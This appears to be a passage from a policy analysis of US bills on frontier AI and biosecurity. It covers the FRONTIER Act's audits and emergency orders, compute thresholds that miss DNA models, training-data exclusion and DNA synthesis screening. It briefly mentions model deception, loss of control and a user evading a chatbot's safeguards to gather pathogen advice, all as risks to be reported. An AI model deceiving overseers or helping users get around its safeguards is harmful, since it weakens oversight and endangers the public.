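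The leading bill of this kind is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three sponsors from each party. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split up the draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees.

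### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. This excludes most specialised biological models. A developer's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous 36 months and including any affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

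| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have an independent verification organisation (IVO) assess it continuously |

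A safety framework has to explain how the company determines whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model. In biology, a company might promise not to release any model that can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The company would choose that threshold, subject to minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

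The annual audit checks whether the company followed its framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

An IVO needs a licence, and it judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings before an official sees them. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company also publishes a redacted version of the report.

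None of this requires an outsider to examine a model before release. A developer could release one between two of the IVO's reports, relying only on its own assessment. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time but doesn't have to. A company must respond to a bad report, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might add that requirement.

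The incident-reporting rules are also a poor fit for biology. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's parameters, loss of control, some kinds of deception by the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It would not cover a customer who had spent a month getting around a company's safeguards and collecting advice on pathogens if nobody had been hurt, although a warning would be most useful at that point. Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks about every three months, but only of risks from their internal use of their models.

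The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for training compute, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. If better methods let developers build models with the same biological capabilities using less compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

### What counts as a biological catastrophe

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. For biology, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave help "that is not publicly available" with a biological weapon. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the casualty threshold as "50+", but the bill requires at least 51.

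The casualty threshold would exclude some serious attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. A contagious virus could easily pass the threshold, because a single release might infect thousands of people, so the threshold matters mostly for toxins and for agents that don't spread from person to person. The $1 billion alternative may not help much, because it covers only property damage or loss, and the costs of an epidemic are largely medical care and lost work.

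The condition about public availability is a bigger problem. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general AI model, but much of what a chatbot can offer a beginner is published knowledge that it has found, sorted and explained. For example, if someone describes a failed attempt to grow a virus, a chatbot might work out what went wrong using a principle that may be in a textbook, even though the diagnosis of that person's experiment isn't.

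An IVO could reasonably count the diagnosis, because the main definition refers to "assistance" and the exclusion covers only "information". The company's lawyers would argue that the model had only rearranged published facts. If they won, the bill would miss much of the uplift that people worry about most. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence saying that tailored advice counts.

One strength of the exclusion is that a company couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one, because another general AI model doesn't count as a public source.

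### One biological finding, step by step

Suppose a very large developer is already selling a model. Virologists working for the developer's IVO find that the model can guide a user past an obstacle in growing a dangerous virus, and no published source explains how to overcome that obstacle. They also find an easy way around the model's safeguards.

The IVO first has to decide whether the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a dangerous ability that exists today could qualify even if nobody knows of an attacker. The company would reply that "imminent" must mean an attack is near, which a biological test can rarely show.

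If the IVO decides that the risk isn't imminent but its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The company then has a week to describe its remedy, and the IVO has another week to judge it. The model stays on sale in the meantime.

If the IVO decides the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then issue a provisional order but does not have to. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

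An order can restrict particular users or uses without shutting down the whole model. The secretary could, for example, suspend detailed virology help for customers whose identity the company hasn't checked. This makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because a mistake wouldn't affect most users.

The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. To keep the restriction in place longer, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding before the provisional order lapses. If the company requests a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes all 30 days to decide, five days remain to issue the final order.

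A final order lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The order must end sooner if the company meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

The company can't go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds, so it might lose sales for six weeks before a judge looks at the case. The federal district court in Washington can then set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges rarely overrule an agency on a technical question under that standard, so a company would have trouble winning if its only evidence was a virologist who disagreed with the government's.

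Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. The maximum penalty for lesser failures, such as denying the IVO access to records, is $1 million a day.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone unconnected with the company who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. Allowing the outside check to come after release is therefore a serious flaw for open-weight models.

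The emergency procedure would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they apparently did in June. Developers would know which rules applied, but if the commerce secretary refused to act on an alarming biological result, no other official could restrict the model because of that risk.

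### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these levels as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which seems reasonable in principle but is hard to do here because the likelihoods and sizes are difficult to estimate.

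If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and a model that brings the public $5 billion in benefits would pass. If the added chance is instead one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the same model fails. Nobody can currently estimate that probability to within a factor of ten, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

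The definition also counts the benefits of the whole model. A model that is very good at writing software could have poor biological safeguards and still pass, because its benefits to programmers would outweigh the biological risk. A stricter test would require the developer to reduce the risk further if it could do so at reasonable cost. Under the bill's definition, a company whose model already passes would not have to add a filter that would halve the remaining risk for $1 million.

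The bill's approach has some merit, though, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably keep every capable model off the market, including those that help researchers develop vaccines. The Under Secretary could also make the test more workable by requiring IVOs to publish their assumptions, or by setting a minimum standard for biological safeguards that every model must meet, regardless of its benefits.

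### Who chooses the examiner

The bill requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses its examiner and presumably pays it, much as bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave excellent ratings to many mortgage securities that turned out to be very risky.

The incentive could be stronger here because an IVO with few clients can't easily afford to lose one. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, and it doesn't repeat for IVOs the ban on fees that depend on the result. The Under Secretary would have to cover both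 in the rules on conflicts of interest.

The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and it loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to have unacceptable safeguards. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO might therefore report every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which could make the few important biological findings hard to pick out.

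Victims of an attack could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused it. Without that protection, perhaps nobody would agree to assess the risk of a pandemic, since no insurer could cover the claims. But with it, the threat of losing a licence would be nearly the only incentive for IVOs to be honest.

Congress could stop developers from choosing and directly paying their own examiners by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and funding the IVOs with a levy on the industry. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Developers might object to giving an assigned IVO access to their secrets, although they would have to give the same access to an IVO they chose.

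To assess biological risks, an IVO needs people who understand dangerous viruses as well as AI, but the bill doesn't require it to employ any. It can hire specialist subcontractors, and the Under Secretary can consult expert panels on particular risks before granting a licence. For developers that are already very large, the duty to have an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified.

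### Small companies and large ones

Rules that big companies help to write can protect them from smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this because a university or start-up whose models stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under it, and only the largest companies need an IVO.

The tiers create the opposite problem, because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold to move up. A start-up that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even though its model could help someone make a weapon as much as a model from a company with high sales. The start-up would have to publish a report with each model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, and it wouldn't have to assess biological risk.

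Large developers have good reasons to like this sort of law. OpenAI and others already publish safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one adds little to their work and brings less careful competitors up to the same level. After an accident, they could point to a licensed examiner's approval. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, who says that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside auditing. They might do so because the rules are sensible or because the rules require little that the companies don't already do.

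Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft turns a framework the company published in June 2026 into legislative text. The framework would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a start-up that spends enough on research would be covered even if it had no sales.

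Under Anthropic's draft, developers would test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators would regularly review the developers and their models. This is broader than the FRONTIER Act, which applies IVO review only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. But the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department, which may be easier than getting the licence that IVOs need. Like IVOs, they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

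Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most over who can halt a model. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could do so, and only at the Commerce Department's request. A developer would therefore get an independent decision before losing any sales, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait six weeks for one. But the judge would have to understand the virology quickly, and the model might stay available until the hearing.

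Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since the export controls in June halted access to two of its models. But that doesn't make a safeguard against arbitrary orders a bad idea. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary act immediately and requiring a judge to review the order within a few days.

### Two House plans on one day

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan, who was rewriting the bill, released a summary of the new version but not the full text. The new version would let states keep AI laws that are more protective than the federal one.

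Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She could probably do so in a Democratic House, but losing him would make it harder to find Republican votes in the Senate. Politico also reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build other AI systems. None of the reported changes is about biology, but broader incident reporting could help if it covered cases where a customer gets around the safeguards but no one has been hurt yet.

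Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Her statement doesn't specify whose, but Hashim and colleagues report that government staff would do the testing. Beyer said that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

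| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Licensed IVO, for the very largest | Registered outside evaluator | "An outside set of eyes"; government testers, according to Hashim and colleagues |
| Who can halt a model | Commerce secretary, with later court review | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Federal government, in an emergency |
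| Effect on state laws | Overrides them in three areas | Overrides some | Lets states be stricter |

### State laws

The biggest dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about its preemption of state law. Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at laws that regulate the safety of frontier models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

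As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

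The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new if it was in force before the federal law, but the sponsors clearly assume in their summary that the bill would override SB 53.

The bill also creates a timing problem because it doesn't delay preemption, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and the first IVO assessments would come later still. In the meantime, a developer might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to plan for biological risk. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

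The argument for a single national rule is stronger for biological weapons than for most other uses of AI. A chatbot released in California is available in every state, and a virus made with its help could spread to any of them. Few people are qualified to test for this danger, and repeating the work for several states would waste their time. Conflicting disclosure rules could be dangerous if one state made a company publish details that another let it redact.

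Republicans and the technology industry usually make a broader argument about cost. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on its economist's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which states passed 131 in 2025 alone, so it doesn't show what three safety laws for a few very large developers would cost.

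Supporters of a federal minimum doubt that Congress can keep up. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn existing state protections into a "federal ceiling". That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. They warned that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

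One of the signatories was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying at a debate on 1 December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His complaint applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption clause has no end date. But Fiefia also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would include most biological ones.

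The weaknesses in the bill's treatment of biology are a good reason to prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed. If a court decided that tailored laboratory advice was "publicly available", or if developers did not report attempted misuse because nobody had yet been hurt, a state could fix the problem for any company that did business there, whereas under the original bill only Congress could.

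Under a federal minimum, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. That could be hard for a bill like Fiefia's own, which failed this year after the White House opposed it. It would have given large developers 15 days to report a safety incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but it would also have let whistleblowers sue, which might help if a company hid a bad biological result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the FRONTIER Act as introduced lacks the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

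A court that compared the federal and state requirements as a whole would have no obvious way to decide which were more protective. If it compared them clause by clause, a developer in Utah would follow the federal deadline for reporting incidents and the state rule for whistleblowers, and might have to follow a different combination in another state.

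## Assessing specialised biological models and their training data

Most of the bills for compulsory assessment use training compute to determine which models must be assessed. This works tolerably for chatbots, which have generally become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. But a model trained on DNA can be far smaller than a leading chatbot and still perform biological tasks that the chatbot can't. Some biosecurity specialists therefore want federal assessment to focus on the few biological AI models that could do serious harm, whatever their size.

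### The hearing of December 2025

In testimony to the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 December 2025, the Johns Hopkins physician Jassi Pannu argued that biological models had received much less attention than LLMs (Pannu, 2025, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*). CAISI was already working with the big developers to test whether LLMs could help people create biological threats, but nobody was doing the same for biological models. Developers often released new biological models without even a basic safety assessment.

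Under her proposal, Congress would first authorise CAISI to list "capabilities of concern", meaning things a biological model might be able to do that could harm society as a whole, such as designing a virus that escapes vaccine immunity. CAISI would revise the list at least every six months. Models that might have a listed capability would be examined more closely, and researchers could carry on building and sharing the rest.

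The list has to describe abilities because a developer's purpose is a poor guide to a model's risk. Pannu pointed out that a model for designing harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy could also design a more dangerous virus. A rule that exempted medical research would not cover that model.

She wanted CAISI to develop ways of assessing these models both before anyone builds them and before release. At the earlier stage there is no model to test, so the assessment would presumably resemble the review of a research plan, covering what data the team will use and what it expects the model to do. If an assessment found that a model could design working viruses of many kinds, the standards might require the developer to keep its code and trained parameters private. That goes further than S. 2938, under which a developer could publish such a model after taking part in the tests.

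Pannu also asked Congress to have NIH specify when a human biosafety expert must review genetic changes proposed by an AI model. The NIH guidelines assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change, so a laboratory safety committee can ask what the change is for and judge the risk. An AI model may propose changes that nobody chose, drawing on anything in its training data.

Another witness, Matthew McKnight, focused more on defence. McKnight, who runs the biosecurity business of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, told members that the tools for designing proteins "can be turned around" to interpret a suspicious sample. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, he described software that scores whether someone has genetically engineered an organism, and work on using AI to infer what a DNA sequence does. Ginkgo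 develops this kind of monitoring, so McKnight had a commercial reason to recommend it. Still, if defenders rely on biological models, a rule that made all of them harder to build or share would also weaken defence, which is a good reason for Congress to keep the list short.

Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought the hearing had its priorities wrong. Clarke (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, accused the Trump administration of having "decimated" the country's tools for pandemic preparedness, leaving it less ready than ever for a virus of any origin. Her criticism has merit, because testing AI models will not detect an outbreak or treat a patient. But prevention has weaknesses too. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, describes a Capitol Hill discussion whose speakers warned that no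 single authority coordinates biosafety and biosecurity across the federal government, and that existing bodies lack the capacity to develop new biosecurity solutions.

### Why a compute threshold misses them

A standard rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the units of data the model learns from, which for a DNA model can be single genetic letters. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it, which add up to the factor of six.

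Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released with its collaborators in February 2025. The largest version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations, about 45 times the estimate for Evo 2. The formula is approximate, but Evo 2 would still fall below the threshold if the estimate were ten times too low. A model of the same size would need to be trained on more than 400 trillion genetic letters to reach it.

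Congress could set a lower threshold for biology, as President Biden's 2023 order did. That order set the threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and training Evo 2 took about 22 times that many. But its predecessor, Evo, fell below even this threshold. It had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Yet researchers used adapted versions of both models to design new bacterial viruses in 2025.

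Lowering the compute threshold again would bring in many harmless models. Compute measures how much training a model had, but in biology what the model was trained on matters at least as much. A large model trained on crop genes might pose no danger, while a much smaller one trained on detailed influenza experiments might be dangerous.

Compute thresholds can reach some biological work indirectly. Because the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning, a company that adapted a very large general model for biology might have duties under the bill. An AI agent can also operate a biological model for a user, which, as Pannu noted, makes such tools easier for non-experts to use. Testers can give a large LLM biological software and see what the two can do together, as government testers did in 2024. But no test of the LLM would cover an expert who runs the biological model directly.

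### Four developers under two bills

Four hypothetical developers illustrate this. The first is a company with $20 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending. The second is a company with $10 million in revenue that has spent $500 million of its investors' money. The third is a university laboratory that trained its model on the genomes of viruses that infect people. The fourth is a foreign company with no US assets that lets anyone download its general-purpose model.

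| Model | Training compute | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant developer's general model | 5 × 10^26 | Developer must take part in federal testing | Report with each model, safety framework, annual audit and continuous IVO assessment |
| Small firm's general model | 2 × 10^26 | Same duties as the giant | Report with each model and reports of serious incidents |
| University's biological model | 2 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties |
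| Foreign company's open-weight general model | 2 × 10^26 | Same duties on paper, but hard to enforce | Above the compute threshold, but duties hard to enforce |

The university's model may be the only one of the four that can design a viral genome, and it is the only one below both thresholds. Neither bill would apply to it, or to a biological model of the same size if the foreign company published one instead.

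S. 2938 would apply to any "person" who develops a system above the threshold, regardless of revenue. Its fine of at least $1 million a day would use up the small firm's annual revenue within ten days. The FRONTIER Act would require little of the firm because its sales are so low.

Officials could do little to bring the university's model under either bill later. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary who could raise the bill's thresholds by rule after reviews, which PolicyRisk says would happen at least every two years. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The threshold is already 45 times too high to cover Evo 2, so raising it would exclude the model by a wider margin. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a definition based on biological abilities, but the joint resolution approving it would have to pass both chambers and be signed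 by the president, like a new law.

Both are slow by the standards of the field. About seven months passed between the release of Evo 2 and the announcement of the AI-designed bacterial viruses, in which time CAISI could have revised Pannu's list once.

Senator Warner's S. 5061 comes closer to what Pannu wants, because its board could include virus design among the abilities that bring a model under the law. But the board might address hacking first and not turn to biology for a long time.

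### How to test a model that writes DNA

Testers have to choose the right models to assess and also find a way to judge their output. A virologist can mark a chatbot's answer, but no virologist can tell just by reading a genetic sequence from a biological model whether it would work.

Testers can start on a computer. They have the model predict the effects of mutations that laboratories have already measured, then compare its predictions with the published results. This is inexpensive and safe, but it only shows how well the model predicts the effects of small changes to known viruses. A model could do that well and still be bad at designing a new virus, or the reverse.

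The conclusive test is to build what the model designed and see what it does. For a dangerous human virus, that would mean creating what the assessment is supposed to prevent. The July 2026 policy would bar federal funding for the experiment if it counted as dangerous gain of function. Testers could instead have the model design something harmless, such as a virus that infects only bacteria, but neither success nor failure would show whether it could design a virus that infects people.

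Pannu acknowledged that experts haven't agreed on which abilities matter most or how to test for them. That supports her request to fund CAISI to develop methods. It also means that Congress couldn't yet sensibly require biological models to pass a test before release, because there is no agreed standard for passing. Congress could start with a smaller requirement, such as having developers tell CAISI when they plan to train a model on data about dangerous human viruses, which a university could do in an afternoon.

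### Leaving dangerous data out

Government could also act before a model is trained, by controlling the data. Pannu wants to restrict access to a small set of new information about pathogens, above all comprehensive records of the effects of specific genetic changes in a potential pandemic virus. A model would need such records to learn how to make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity.

Pannu and her colleagues have drafted a scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The controls get stricter as the danger of the data increases relative to its usefulness. At the highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system in which approved users can analyse data under supervision. Pannu wants the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to turn the scheme into a standard federal framework.

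For now, some developers decide for themselves what to leave out of their training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. In their own tests, this worked. The model performed very badly on those viruses, and its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses were little better than chance.

The protection was partly reversible. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black, Moritz Hanke, Pannu and colleagues further trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model then got better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses. It could also identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although that virus wasn't in the added data. It did so only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing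 and 1 is perfect.

The experiment showed that someone with the right skills can undo some of the exclusion once a model's parameters are public. Leaving out data should therefore stop a casual user more reliably than a trained scientist, which is a problem because trained scientists are the main worry about biological models. However, a score of 0.6 wouldn't be much use to an attacker, and the experiment didn't show that the retrained model could design a working human virus.

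Results for LLMs have been more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of fairly small language models. The models still lacked this knowledge after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. But they could still use the dangerous information if a prompt or search tool supplied it.

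In both experiments, the missing knowledge was still available elsewhere. Leaving data out of a model does little to stop anyone who can get the same data and add it back, so exclusion works best when somebody also controls access to the data. Pannu's proposal would control access only to new and especially sensitive records. It would not cover the many viral genomes already in public databases, and Black's team needed only genomes.

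### Bills that make data easier to use

Most of the legislation on biological data aims to make the data easier to use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069) would have NIST write the definitions and standards that make certain biological datasets "ready for use" in AI models. Laboratories record their results in incompatible ways, and reconciling them can take a developer months. Common standards would help people build better models for medicine and farming, but would probably also help people build more dangerous ones unless the standards also specified which data to protect.

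The Web of Biological Data Act does more for security. It follows a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that a central office in the Energy Department manage and store biological data. Pannu urged Congress to pass it because it includes tiers of access to prevent misuse. Its main purpose is still to give American researchers more and better data, and much of its security benefit would depend on which data the office put in the restricted tiers.

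OpenAI endorsed both bills in September 2026, along with the Scale Biology Act. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports the company's view that they would help keep AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The access tiers may do that, but the description is generous for a bill on data standards. OpenAI would also benefit from a large supply of well-organised biological data, as would any company that builds AI for science.

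The timing is a reason to settle the access rules soon. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to bring federal scientific datasets together for AI, including AI for biology. Sorting sensitive records from harmless ones is much easier while a collection is being assembled than after thousands of people have copied it.

### The objection from open science

Many biologists dislike any restriction on data because their field depends on sharing it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers were working from it within days. A system of applications and approvals might have delayed them by weeks. It would also be hardest on small laboratories and on scientists in poorer countries, who have the least help with paperwork and are often the first to see a new disease.

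Pannu replies that the controls would leave the vast majority of biological data alone. The genome of a newly discovered virus isn't a comprehensive record of what its mutations do, so the restrictions she describes needn't have covered the data that vaccine designers used in 2020. She also points out that scientists already accept privacy limits on access to health records and people's genetic data, and that research on them continues. Not all biologists oppose such controls, and more than 100 researchers endorsed targeted ones in 2025 at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on precautions for the first genetic engineering experiments.

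The privacy comparison is limited because the dangerous part of pathogen data may also be the useful part. Hospital records are sensitive because of whom they describe, so researchers can often remove the names and still learn what they need. During the pandemic, laboratories measured how mutations in the COVID-19 virus affected its ability to escape antibodies, and other scientists used the published results to judge which new variants to worry about. A thorough set of such measurements is close to Pannu's example of data that needs protection.

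Even narrow controls on that sort of data would have real drawbacks, and how serious they were would depend on practical details such as how long approval takes, whether foreign scientists can apply and who can lift the restrictions in an outbreak. However, officials can open a restricted dataset later if they decide they were too cautious, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

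## Mandatory screening of DNA orders

Supporters of mandatory DNA screening want the law to apply when someone turns a design into physical material. Data restrictions and pre-release tests apply earlier and can't control a model that people have already downloaded. Suppliers would have to check an order the same way whether the customer copied the sequence from a journal or got it from a Chinese open-weight model. Congress wouldn't have to define a frontier model or choose a compute threshold, and the rule would also apply to attackers who had never used AI.

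### How suppliers screen orders

In nucleic acid synthesis screening, software compares the ordered DNA or RNA with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier verifies the customer's identity. If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order. Gammack, drawing on his experience as an executive at a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

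A match doesn't prove bad intent, so the check on the customer matters as much as the software.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and that private organisations had developed screening software for suppliers by the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, wrote a common protocol for checking both orders and customers. Gammack calls this useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so suppliers that screen may lose sales to competitors that skip it.

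The government first issued voluntary guidance. The health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends checks by suppliers and by makers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA in a laboratory). A 2024 White House framework went further by requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own screening.

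President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told officials to revise or replace that framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, a stricter standard took effect on 13 October 2026. It required suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram noted on 2 October that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The White House issued its new policy about three weeks after the standard took effect.

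### The policy of 5 November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will work with the Department of Agriculture to keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

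To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a tool that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the tools must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Direct reporting is a safeguard in case a supplier is reluctant to report its own customer.

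NIST has most of the technical work. It must write standards for screening and for verifying screening tools, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It must also test tools and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could claim to screen well without anyone checking.

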